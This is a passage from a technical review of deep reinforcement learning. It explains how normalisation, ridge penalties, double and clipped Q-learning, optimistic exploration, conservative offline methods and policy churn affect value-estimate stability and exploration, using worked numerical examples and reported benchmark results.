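DR3 adds the sum of φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′), times a coefficient, to the loss. Kumar and colleagues combined it with two methods for learning from fixed data: CQL, which penalises erroneous Q-values, and REM, which uses an ensemble of Q-functions. The table gives normalised scores on 17 Atari games, averaged over a long training run so that a late collapse lowers a method's score.

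| Data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of the recording | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% of the recording | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% of the recording | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

Another test started from a well-trained network with small dot products and continued training it. With DQN and CQL, the dot products grew and the policy got worse, although the loss stayed small. Adding DR3 largely prevented the decline.

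Small dot products alone are not evidence of learning, because a network whose features are all zero also has them. The scores show that DR3 preserves something useful, but they still fell from their peak with long training. The experiments also do not establish how well the penalty works for an agent that collects its own data.

### What layer normalisation bounds

Layer normalisation rescales the activity of a layer separately for each input. Suppose four units output 1, 3, 5 and 7. Layer normalisation subtracts their mean, 4, and divides by their standard deviation, 2.24, which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the original outputs were a thousand times larger, the result would be the same. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) also divides by the square root of the number of units, so the normalised vector has a length of at most 1.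 *Squeezing More from the Stream* omits this last division.

If the last layer directly receives a list of activations scaled to length 1, no Q-value can exceed the length of that layer's weights. An unseen action therefore can't get an enormous estimate just because its input produces unusually large activations.

Normalisation also limits the kernel. If features have length 1, the last-layer kernel of a state-action pair with itself is 1, and its kernel with the successor pair is at most 1. Since γ is below 1, the last layer's part of a small update always reduces the TD error that produced the update, unlike in the two-state example.

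Updates at several states can still combine to cause divergence. Suppose two states have estimates u and v, and both lead to a third state, which has the estimate 0.71(u + v) and which the learner never updates. The states' feature vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), all of length 1. Rewards are zero and γ is 0.9. If u and v are both 10, the estimate at the third state is 14.1 and both targets are 12.7. The updates raise u and v, which raises the targets too.

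Gallici and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the last layer's weights. To see how strong it has to be, suppose these weights differ from the fixed point by v, which shifts the estimate at s by p and the estimate at s′ by q. The update moves the weights back toward the fixed point if p(γq − p) is negative on average. This product is at most γ²q²/4, and with features of length 1, q² is at most ‖v‖². A ridge penalty above γ²/4 therefore outweighs it, whatever the distribution of the data. In the example with three states, p(γq − p) is about 27 for an error of 10 in each weight, and a penalty of γ²/4 contributes −40.5.

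The hidden layers add further terms, which shrink as the network gets wider. With a small penalty on their weights too, there is some finite width above which the updates are stable without a target network or replay buffer. The theorem does not give this width. Its other assumptions are as follows:

- The rewards, states, actions and weights are bounded, if necessary by projecting the weights back into a fixed region.
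- The data come from a fixed distribution that doesn't change with the policy.
- The step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.
- The activation functions are smooth, which excludes ReLU.

The proof also uses an update that takes the next action from a policy, without an explicit maximum, so the proof doesn't show what happens when the greedy policy keeps changing. Gallici and colleagues point out that convergence to a fixed point doesn't make the values correct.

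The penalty can make the value estimates badly wrong. Suppose a single state with a feature of 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step. For γ = 0.99, its true value is 100. A penalty of γ²/4, or 0.245, lowers the estimate to 1/(0.01 + 0.245), which is about 3.9. The theorem therefore guarantees stability partly through a penalty that can remove most of the value, as the ridge penalties in linear TD did. Gallici and colleagues recommend using the penalty sparingly. On Baird's counterexample a small one was enough, and layer normalisation provided most of the stabilising effect. None of their other experiments needed the penalty.

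### PQN's results and speed

The PQN agent plays many copies of an environment in parallel and trains on the latest short stretch of experience from all of them. It has no large replay buffer or target network. Its multi-step targets use a constant λ, as in Peng's Q(λ).

On a set of ten Atari games, PQN scored higher than PPO and trained in 1 hour, compared with 2.5 for PPO. It also beat double DQN over the same number of frames with about a sixteenth of the updates. With an extra 100 million frames, which took half an hour, PQN matched Rainbow's median score across all 57 games. Rainbow takes about three days per game. Gallici and colleagues conclude that PQN can be 50 times as fast. Rainbow needed slightly fewer frames, so PQN's advantage is in computing time. PQN reached human level in 40 games, and most of its worst results were in games where exploration is hard.

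The agent also did well outside Atari. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, it scored 16% and PPO scored 15.3%, both using recurrent networks. In the hardest battles of a game for teams of agents, it learned to coordinate in about 10 minutes, while an older Q-learning method took an hour.

These results reflect more than normalisation, because PQN also weakens the other two parts of the triad. It trains on fresh data from the current policy, which makes learning less off-policy, and uses multi-step targets, which rely less on bootstrapping. In separate tests, layer normalisation clearly improved PQN on Atari, and a λ of 0.65 was much better than one-step targets. A version with a replay buffer of a million transitions reached the same final score but took six times as long.

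Others have since built on PQN. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), for instance, gives it a new image-processing network for Atari. Gallici and colleagues had found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit across a batch of inputs, could harm PQN when they applied it throughout the network, but this result has not held up.

Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, traced the failure to PQN's use of running averages in batch normalisation when choosing actions and computing targets. Batch normalisation can use either the mean and spread of the current batch or running averages from earlier batches. Running averages suit a finished network, but in reinforcement learning they can lag behind the changing network and data. With current-batch statistics throughout, batch normalisation reached a final score of 4.59 on 26 games,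 compared with 4.14 for layer normalisation. When both used a cross-entropy loss, they tied at about 4.67.

This fix suits agents that act in many environments at once. An agent in a single environment has a batch of one input, so the batch mean equals that input and subtracting it always gives zero.

### Many updates per environment step

Experience is often slow to collect, so an agent may make several updates for every step in the environment. With too many updates per step, however, agents often stop improving. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues attributed this to overfitting to early experience. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues repeated the 2022 study's main experiment in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) and found a different cause.

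In one experiment, a soft actor-critic agent collected 1,000 random samples, trained on them for up to 100,000 updates and then continued normally. The Q-values grew to extreme sizes during these initial updates. With more initial updates, the values grew larger and agents started learning later, but many recovered once new data had corrected the values. Others got stuck after their features had collapsed into a few dimensions.

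The values were far too large even for the transitions in the buffer, which a network that had merely overfitted would have predicted correctly. Hussing and colleagues think the divergence starts when the actor picks an action that isn't in the buffer and the critic overestimates its value. The inflated target produces a large gradient, and Adam's running averages carry its effect into later updates.

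To test the first part of this explanation, they added a penalty that kept the actor close to the actions in the buffer. The values then grew much less, though still too much. The evidence about Adam is weaker, because its averages and the values grew together, which doesn't show which drove the other. The penalty restricts exploration, so it isn't a good permanent remedy. Weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, helped only partly.

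Their remedy divides the features by their length before the last layer:

φ ← φ/‖φ‖

The earlier layers then determine only the direction of the features, and the last layer sets the size of the values. An agent with this change began to learn immediately after the 100,000 updates on the 1,000 samples. Its average Q-value was about a tenth of its return, which is plausible for a discount of 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps.

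Hussing and colleagues then compared agents on 15 simulated control tasks. The normalised agent with 8 updates per step had about the same average return as an ordinary agent with 32 updates and periodic network resets. The normalised agent did slightly worse with 32 updates than with 8. Resetting only its actor recovered much of the lost return, so the critic's divergence was not the only problem.

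### Normalised critics since 2024

Dividing by the length can discard information. In the two-state example, it turns both features into 1. A becomes 1 − γ = 0.1, so learning is stable, but the two estimates are always equal. With rewards of −8 and 2, both estimates converge to −30, although the true values are 10 and 20.

Adding a constant second feature solves this. The feature vectors become (1, 1) and (2, 1), which still point in different directions after each is divided by its length. With two weights, the learner converges to the correct values. The agent SimbaV2, from *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds such a constant to its inputs for the same reason.

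SimbaV2 scales the hidden features and the weights of each linear layer to length 1, then uses separate trainable factors to adjust the scale of each output. It also predicts values by classification and divides rewards by running statistics, so the size of the returns has less effect on the gradients. These constraints are meant to keep training stable as networks and the amount of computation grow.

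Other critics combine batch normalisation with weights of fixed length. Palenicek and colleagues tested this on C51, an Atari agent that learns the distribution of returns, with up to 12 updates per step. Plain C51 and C51 with layer normalisation stopped improving at 2 to 4 updates per step and then got worse. The combined method had an average score over training 11.5 times that of C51 at its usual ratio of one update every four steps, and maintained that score at 12 updates per step. With 8 updates per step, its final score beat that of plain C51 in all 26 games.

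The comparison covers only 5 million frames per game and three random seeds. Only the agents with fixed-length weights had a learning rate that declined during training, so some of the gain may be due to that decline rather than to normalisation.

The effect of batch normalisation also depends on which statistics it uses. C51 averaged 48% of its ordinary score over training when its target network used running averages, and 154% when it used statistics from the current batch. But the best choice depends on the purpose of the calculation. In *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), learning was stable when one use of the critic relied on running averages, and clearly worse when it relied on batch statistics. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) adds that most of this research concerns off-policy learning and that on-policy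 results remain mixed.

### How growing weights slow learning

Normalisation can also almost stop learning without any sign of instability. Doubling all the weights of a layer before layer normalisation doubles the layer's outputs, and the normalisation removes the change. The network still computes the same function, but the gradient with respect to these weights is half as large, and a step of a given size turns the longer weight vector through a smaller angle.

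*Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as an effective learning rate. For plain gradient descent, the effective rate is α/‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector, so it falls to a hundredth if the weights grow tenfold. For an optimiser that removes the size of the gradient, as Adam roughly does, it is α/‖θ‖, and the same growth reduces it to a tenth.

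The weights tend to grow during training. Rescaling them doesn't change the output, so the gradient is at right angles to the weight vector. A step of 0.1 at right angles to a vector of length 1 gives a new length of √1.01, or about 1.005. Each gradient descent update lengthens the vector in this way, and nothing shortens it again.

The estimates stay bounded, and the greedy policy changes less and less, as it would if the learner had converged. A program can detect the problem by recording the length of the weights in each normalised layer.

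Lyle and colleagues show the effect with an image classifier that has to memorise random labels, which they replace 500 times. The normalised network's weights grew, its gradients shrank and it did worse on later sets of labels. Restoring the weights to their original length after each set preserved the network's ability to learn.

Normalize-and-Project puts layer normalisation before every nonlinear function and regularly rescales each layer's weights to their initial length. Weight growth then no longer lowers the effective learning rate, which stays at the value set in the program. But with a constant learning rate, a Rainbow agent trained this way often did worse than one whose weights grew freely, and in some games it failed to improve at all, because the decline caused by weight growth had been helping. When the learning rate was explicitly lowered from 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ during training,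 Normalize-and-Project outperformed both Rainbow and Rainbow with layer normalisation on 57 Atari games.

Some slowing is useful because small steps average out noise and allow finer distinctions between values. Lyle and colleagues think this explains why weight decay often harms Q-learning agents. In a normalised layer, weight decay keeps the weights small and the effective learning rate high, so parts of the value function that need small steps never become accurate.

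A decline that suits one game can be much too fast for a sequence of games. Lyle and colleagues trained agents on ten games in turn, for 20 million frames each, and then repeated the sequence. In the second round, their agent learned about as well as a new network, while Rainbow did badly with or without layer normalisation. The test was somewhat favourable, because the program restarted the optimiser and learning-rate schedule at each change of game, which is possible only when the changes are known.

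### Dormant units and resets

Growing weights are one of several possible causes of lost plasticity. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also discusses saturated units and a loss surface that becomes more sharply curved. Unlike a divergent learner, which changes its estimates too much, a learner that has lost plasticity can no longer change them enough, and stronger damping makes this worse.

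A ReLU unit is dormant if its input is negative in nearly every state. Its output is then zero, and so is the gradient that would change it. Lyle and colleagues show that layer normalisation can help a dormant unit recover if it is applied before the ReLU. The unit's input still affects the layer's mean and standard deviation, which affect the active units, so a small gradient reaches the dormant unit. Adam enlarges small gradients, which gives the unit a chance to become active again. If normalisation comes after the ReLU, the gradient remains zero.

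Dormant units do not always prevent learning, as Bu and colleagues found with their HalfCheetah critics. But at 16 updates per step, those agents improved more with periodic critic resets than without them in all six paired comparisons, so something in the old critics was still limiting the agents.

Palenicek and colleagues found that plain C51 had the most dormant units, the versions with layer normalisation had fewer, and those with batch normalisation had the fewest. Agents with fewer dormant units also tended to score higher. This doesn't show that dormant units caused the difference in scores, since normalisation also changes many other things.

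A full reset replaces the weights with new random ones and retrains the network on the replay buffer. It removes extreme values, dormant units and overly large weights without anyone having to identify which one caused the problem. It also discards the current policy and every useful feature, leaving only the buffer, so resets are of little use to a streaming agent that stores no data. They also take a lot of computation, because the agent has to repeat much of its earlier training.

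Narrower resets keep more of what the network has learned. A program can reset only the actor, only dormant units, or only layers with a few extreme weights, which it can identify using the spike ratio. In Lyle and colleagues' tests with random labels, resetting dormant units was one of the best remedies for ordinary networks. It was also the only remedy that did not work better when combined with Normalize-and-Project, perhaps because its inventors designed it for networks without normalisation.

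Normalisation and resets can complement each other. In Hussing and colleagues' tests with 32 updates per step, the normalised agent with full resets had the highest average return. But resets can't help an agent that has never found any reward, because its buffer contains little worth relearning. On four tasks with a simulated dog, soft actor-critic with resets did no better than random play, even with 32 updates per step. With normalised features, it learned all four with one update per step and no resets. Adding periodic resets and increasing to 8 updates per step improved it further, to about the level of TD-MPC2, a strong method that plans with a learned model of the environment.

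## Pessimistic value estimates and the actions they rule out

Layer normalisation limits how large an estimate can get, but the max operator still favours whichever action the learner overestimates most. The usual remedies deliberately lower the target by taking the value from a second estimate or subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. They also lower the estimates of actions the agent has rarely tried, and an agent that avoids those actions can't discover that their estimates are too low.

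### Double Q-learning

The method that van Hasselt introduced in *Double Q-learning* (2010) keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and picks one at random to update after each step. The update for Q_A is

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a) ]

where a* is the action with the highest value in s′ according to Q_A. The update for Q_B swaps the two tables. Because the tables learn from different transitions, an action that Q_A overrates by luck gets a separate valuation from Q_B. The agent itself can act on the average of both.

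In one test, the agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets at roulette or walk away. A bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 updates of every action, ordinary Q-learning with step sizes of 1/n valued each bet at about $22.65, so the agent would have kept betting. Step sizes that fell more slowly reduced this to about $9.60. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

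Double Q-learning can also underestimate action values. Suppose s′ has two actions, worth 1 and 0. If noise gives the worse action the higher value in Q_A 20% of the time, the value from Q_B averages 0.8 instead of 1. Van Hasselt proves that this kind of estimate is never too high on average, and is too low on average whenever there is some chance of picking an inferior action. In the tabular case, the error fades as the estimates improve, and the method converges to the optimal values.

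*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) adapted the idea to DQN by using the target network as the second estimate. The two networks share many of their errors, so some overestimation remains. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, instead trained two Q-functions, as separate outputs of one network, on different batches. The target for the first is

r + γ Q̄₂(s′, a*), where a* has the highest value in s′ according to Q̄₁

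and the bars denote target networks. This agent beat double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less. It also updated each Q-function only half as often as double DQN does, and refreshed its targets half as often per environment step. The result therefore reflects the whole combination, but it is a case where fewer updates went together with better learning.

### The minimum of two critics

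In actor-critic methods, double DQN's correction does little. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, explain that the policy changes so slowly that the current and target networks remain nearly alike. Two separately trained critics worked better but still overestimated, since they learn from the same buffer and from each other's targets. TD3 therefore uses the lower of the two values, a method called clipped double Q-learning:

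target = r + γ min(Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′))

Here a′ is the action the actor would take in s′. Soft actor-critic also uses the minimum.

Fujimoto and colleagues accept that this target can be too low. The policy favours overestimated actions, which carries their errors into further targets, but it avoids underestimated ones, so their errors don't spread. This is a good argument about stability, but an action that the policy avoids also gets no new data, so its estimate may never be corrected.

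Whether the minimum is too low depends on the number of actions. The table extends the earlier example, in which every action is worth 0 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1, and gives the average value used in the target.

| Value used in the target | Two actions | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single estimate | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Double Q-learning | 0 | 0 |
| Highest minimum of two estimates | −0.13 | 0.89 |
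| Highest minimum of four estimates | −0.76 | −0.05 |

With two actions, taking the minimum of two value estimates is slightly too pessimistic, and taking the minimum of four is far too pessimistic. With ten actions, taking the minimum of four is about right.

### Larger ensembles

An ensemble of critics allows finer control. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) gives the general form of the pessimistic value as

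mean of the critics − β × standard deviation of the critics

With two critics, β = 1 gives the smaller of the two estimates. If the estimates are 4 and 6, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the result is 5 − 1 = 4. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still trains its critics on a lower bound of this kind. Other methods adjust β during training. Generalized Pessimism Learning, for example, adjusts it based on an estimate of the critic's error.

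Chen and colleagues list several other designs. Maxmin DQN takes the minimum over the whole ensemble, so each extra critic makes it more pessimistic. REDQ takes the minimum over a random subset of the ensemble, so adding critics doesn't make it more pessimistic if the subset stays the same size. TQC has each critic predict a distribution of returns and discards the highest predictions.

Their own agent doesn't take the minimum of several value estimates. It extends double Q-learning to an ensemble, where one member chooses the action in s′ and another estimates its value. They tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 members on four Atari games. Larger ensembles learned faster and scored higher in Alien, Amidar and Bank Heist, while the trend in Breakout was less regular. Since the agent acts on the average of its members, this is evidence that averaging out noise helps, but it doesn't show whether pessimism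 helps.

### Why the familiar action wins

Suppose each critic's estimate equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. The minimum of two such estimates is on average 0.564 standard deviations below the true value (the exact factor is 1/√π). An agent chooses between two actions:

| Action | True value | Standard deviation of each estimate | Average minimum of two |
|---|---|---|---|
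| Unfamiliar | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Familiar | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

Going by these averages, the agent gives up 0.4 each time it takes the familiar action. It collects no data on the other action, so its uncertainty about that action never shrinks and the action's score stays at 0.44 however long training lasts. A little data might change this. If the standard deviation of 1 reflects a single try and falls with the square root of the number of tries, a second try would lower it to 0.71 and raise the score to 0.60.

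Individual estimates vary around these averages. In about 46% of cases, the unfamiliar action still has the higher minimum, so the agent tries it. If the agent compared the means of the two critics instead, it would choose the unfamiliar action about 71% of the time. Acting on an overestimate produces data that correct it, but an underestimate stays uncorrected while the agent avoids that action. Random exploration can lead the agent to try the avoided action, but in continuous control it mostly samples actions close to the current choice.

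*Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) describes how taking the minimum of two critics' estimates reduces overestimation when both are too high, but produces an underestimate when at least one is too low, which makes the agent explore too little.

### Optimism for choosing actions

An optimistic agent adds the uncertainty to its value estimate instead of subtracting it, and it can correct its mistakes by acting on them. Suppose the unfamiliar action is really worth only 0.2. The maximum of two estimates then averages 0.76 for this action and 0.66 for the familiar one, so the agent tries the unfamiliar action. After one try, that action's score drops to 0.60 and the agent goes back to the familiar one, having lost a total of 0.4 in reward.

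But using the maximum in the targets would bring back overestimation, so Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, kept the pessimistic value for learning and used an optimistic one only for collecting data. If an actor maximises a lower bound that has a false peak, the policy concentrates around the peak and stops sampling the more distant actions that would show it to be false. They called this "pessimistic underexploration". As evidence, they plotted the critic and policy of a soft actor-critic agent in six states of the Ant task, and in one of them the policy had become very narrow. The plots don't include the true values, so they can't show that the peak was false.

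Optimistic actor-critic (OAC) chooses each action in three steps:

1. It computes an upper bound, the mean of the two critics plus β times their standard deviation.
2. It finds the direction in which a small change to the policy's average action would raise this bound fastest.
3. It shifts the average action in that direction by a limited amount, leaves the random spread as it was, and samples an action.

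The shift also makes exploration less wasteful. Ordinary random exploration tries actions on both sides of the current policy equally often, although past policies have usually covered one side already. The upper bound never enters a target, so it affects the critic only through the data. The limit on the shift keeps those data fairly close to the policy the agent is learning about, which matters because off-policy learning is one part of the deadly triad.

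With the settings that worked best, OAC explored using a value 4.66 standard deviations above the mean and trained the actor using one 3.65 below it, well under the minimum of the two critics. Ciosek and colleagues found these settings by an automatic search with a single random seed per setting, so the exact figures mean little. They do suggest that an agent can learn from strongly pessimistic values while still exploring with strongly optimistic ones.

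Ciosek and colleagues had not tuned those settings on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot. With four training steps per environment step, OAC reached an average return of 5,033 there (90% confidence interval ±147), compared with 4,586 (±117) for soft actor-critic. OAC also did better on Ant and Hopper, equalled soft actor-critic on Walker, and gave results too variable to judge on HalfCheetah. When the researchers kept the shift but replaced the upper bound with the lower one, performance fell on Humanoid and changed little or not at all elsewhere, so optimism itself made a clear difference only on the hardest of the five tasks.

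Later methods separate learning from acting in other ways. *Efficient Continuous Control with Double Actors and Regularized Critics* (2021) trains two actors and executes whichever proposed action has the higher estimated value. In a toy problem with two gold mines, its agent reached the better mine more often. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) sets the level of pessimism separately for the critic and the actor, and warns that OAC's exploration can be risky when the size of the overestimation is unknown.

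Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Wasserstein Barycenter Soft Actor-Critic*, train a pessimistic actor for the targets and an optimistic one for exploration, and act on a blend of the two. When both actors output normal distributions over a single action, the blend averages their means and standard deviations. If one actor has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the other has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, an equal blend has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The weights change during training. They report that the method needs fewer samples than leading actor-critic methods on simulated robots. One possible weakness is that the action halfway between two good proposals may be bad.

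All these methods need a reasonable measure of uncertainty, and the disagreement between two critics with the same targets is a crude one. Both critics can make the same error, and their agreement then gives the agent no reason to explore. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) adds that an ordinary ensemble doesn't represent how uncertainty about one policy's returns relates to uncertainty about another's. Its critics take the policy as an input, so the agent can compare whole policies whose returns are uncertain. The agent did well on simulated dogs and humanoids with one group of settings.

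Theoretical support for optimism is strongest in simple models. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds scaled noise to the critic's training and proves that the number of samples needed off-policy grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is how far the policy may fall short of the best one. The on-policy bound grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as much data off-policy and sixteen times as much on-policy. The proofs assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

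The best level of pessimism may also change during training. *SHAPO* (2026), a method for safe exploration, keeps pessimism low while data are scarce and raises it later, because strong pessimism at the start would suppress exploration.

### Learning from fixed data

The case for pessimism is much stronger when the agent learns only from recorded data, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. Suppose the familiar action is again worth 0.6, and there are 20 unfamiliar actions, each worth 0 but with an estimate whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the 20 estimates averages 1.87, so an agent that trusts its estimates picks a worthless action. An agent that can act while it learns would need only a few tries to rule out each bad action, but an offline agent would repeat the same mistake every time after deployment. Subtracting two standard deviations from every estimate lowers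 the highest unfamiliar one to −0.13 on average and the familiar one to 0.4, so the agent usually chooses correctly.

Caution is right here because the agent can't test its guesses before someone relies on them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding update, pessimistic value iteration:

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ is large for actions that the data rarely contain, so the resulting policy avoids them even if they are good. An optimistic online method would add a similar term instead of subtracting it.

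Even offline, pessimism isn't always best. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) points out that if the policy that collected the data seldom chose the good actions, their values are uncertain, and optimism may do better. Penalising rare actions therefore works best when the data came from a fairly competent policy.

### Conservative and calibrated Q-learning

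Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no estimate of uncertainty. It adds a penalty to the squared TD error:

average of (Q(s, a) − target)² + η [ average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions ]

The penalty pushes down the values of actions that the current policy would choose and pushes up those in the data. In a table with fixed targets, the loss is smallest when

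Q(s, a) = target − (η/2)(π/μ − 1)

where π is the probability that the policy chooses the action and μ is the action's share of the data in that state. With η = 1, an action that the policy chooses half the time but that makes up 10% of the data ends up 2 below its target. If it makes up 90% of the data, it ends up 0.22 above. For an action that the data don't contain at all, there is no TD error to hold the estimate up, so it keeps falling for as long as the policy might choose that action.

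These low values become a problem if the agent later learns online. Suppose that bootstrapping has spread the penalty so far that a recorded action worth 5 has an estimate of −3, and an unrecorded action worth 1 has an estimate of −4. The agent tries the unrecorded action once by chance, and that action's estimate rises towards 1. The estimate is now higher than the recorded action's, so the agent replaces a good policy with a bad one. The original ranking was correct, but the pessimistic estimates were on a different scale from the real returns.

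Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), published by Mitsuhiko Nakamoto and colleagues in 2023, sets a floor for the penalty. *FORCE* (2026), which uses the method to train robot policies, gives the penalty as

η [ average of max(Q(s, a), Q^μ(s, a)) over the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions ]

where Q^μ is the value under the policy that collected the data. Once an estimate is below Q^μ, the first term stops pushing it down. If the program uses the average recorded return of 5 as the floor for both actions in the example, the unrecorded action starts at about 5. Trying it then lowers its estimate towards 1, and the agent returns to the recorded action. The online data now correct an estimate that is too high, as in optimistic exploration.

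### When an offline agent goes online

Pessimism is only one of the causes of the sharp drop in performance that often occurs when online training begins. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) attributes the drop to the change in the distribution of the data. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL As Online* (2025) found that fine-tuning with implicit Q-learning, another offline method, lowered performance in most of its simulated robot tasks, contrary to earlier reports. In a longer run on Hopper, performance fell sharply at first, then recovered, and after a million steps was better than at the start. A short test could therefore have made a temporary loss look permanent.

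In *OGPO* (2026), the critics alternated between overestimating and underestimating values during fine-tuning, so raising all the estimates would not have been enough. *OGPO* instead applied pessimism to the advantages, the differences in value between actions, which don't change when the estimates for all actions are off by the same amount. The critics' estimates then matched the actual returns more closely.

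Some recent methods partly or entirely drop the offline critic. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that pretrains without a critic, and reports more accurate value estimates during fine-tuning than with the usual approach. It also describes OPT, a 2025 method that trains a new critic on the recorded data and some early online data, then gradually changes the weights given to the old and new critics.

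Other methods apply caution when choosing actions rather than when estimating their values. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy that imitates the data proposes several actions, and the critic only ranks them. The policy seldom proposes actions missing from the data, so their values matter little, and even a plain Q-learning critic performed well. But imitation can rule out untried actions as effectively as low values do. *GoldenStart* (2026) sets the weight on imitation separately for the offline and online phases, because relying on it too much online can stifle exploration.

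*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of method as a setting to tune, since none is best in every environment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one reason. It trained policies from the same recordings, but with different weights on the predicted reward and the uncertainty of a learned model. After fine-tuning, the most pessimistic policy did best when the online task was the same as the recorded one, while the most optimistic policy did best when gravity, friction, noise and rewards had changed.

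That paper's method, HiP3, therefore keeps several policies and uses a simple learning rule to pick one at each step, depending on the state. The table gives average scores over 12 data sets after 100,000 online steps, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is expert play.

| Method | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| MBPO, no offline training | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |

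MBPO, which learns a model of the environment from scratch, scored higher on average than Cal-QL, even though Cal-QL also had recordings to learn from. Part of MBPO's advantage probably comes from the model. Cal-QL's score also depended heavily on the quality of the recording. On the unchanged HalfCheetah task, it scored 15.4 after training on random behaviour and 92.5 after training on a mixture of medium and expert behaviour, while MBPO scored 66.0 without any recording.

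HiP3 has its own advantage because it first tries its policies on the new task to select the best candidates. In a test on four of the changed tasks, using recorded data to select them instead lowered its average only from 82.1 to 78.4. Its performance still drops when online training begins.

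## Exploration under stabilised learning

Pessimistic critics can leave an agent exploring too little. Other stabilising methods can too, because some exploration comes from the instability itself. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value still varies its behaviour if which action ranks highest keeps changing. How an agent explores also affects its stability, since it learns from the data it collects.

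### How fast the greedy policy changes

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind measured the share of states in which a single update changes the greedy action. They compared the network in training with its target network when the target was exactly one update behind, using states from the replay buffer. Across 15 Atari games, the greedy action changed in about 9% of states per update for double DQN. The figure was about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent that has a memory and uses 80 times as much data in each update.

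If each update changes the greedy action in roughly 10% of states, an agent that makes 10 million updates changes its greedy action about a million times per state. A network that learned to classify handwritten digits changed its answer only about ten times per image. In Pong, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions late in training, when the agent played about as well as possible, which means that much of the churn can't have been improvement. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number is about one.

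Several plausible causes of churn had little effect. Most churn was between actions with different effects, and churn rates were similar across games with very different rewards and numbers of actions. The researchers also trained double DQN normally for 50 million frames and then changed one part of the training at a time. Churn stayed high when the data came from a fixed policy or the network learned actual returns instead of bootstrapped targets. It fell sharply only when they froze the earlier layers, leaving a linear learner.

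Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn probably needs both noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every state. Churn persists in the test with actual returns, which involves no bootstrapping, so it is not a symptom of the deadly triad. A target network doesn't remove it either, since churn occurs in double DQN, which already has one.

### Churn as a form of exploration

To test whether churn helps an agent explore, Schaul and colleagues trained four versions of double DQN. Two acted with the target network, which changes only every 120,000 frames, or 7,500 updates. All four kept the usual random exploration for the first 2% of training.

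| Random actions afterwards | Network that chooses the actions | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Current | Baseline |
| None | Current | Good in many games |
| 1% | Target | Sometimes worse |
| None | Target | Often collapses |

Churn can replace random actions in many games, but an agent with neither often fails. The target network also delays the use of new knowledge, though a delay of 120,000 frames is too short to explain the losses.

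Churn explores differently from epsilon-greedy. Random actions are independent of each other, and the next greedy action often undoes their effect. Churn changes the whole policy, which then stays fixed for 16 frames until the next update, so the agent tries short, consistent sequences of actions. Churn also probably favours actions whose estimated values are close to the highest, which is useful in games where a random move can be fatal. The same preference can keep an agent stuck when the action it needs has a low estimate.

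These results support Defazio and Graepel's suspicion that their Atari agents explored mainly through noise in the weights. They also complicate comparisons between stabilising techniques, because a technique may improve the estimates but lower the score by removing unintended exploration. Schaul and colleagues suggest that researchers may have discarded good ideas for this reason, and that years of tuning may have selected agents with a useful amount of churn. They admit that they have no evidence that this happened.

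### Why reducing churn can also help

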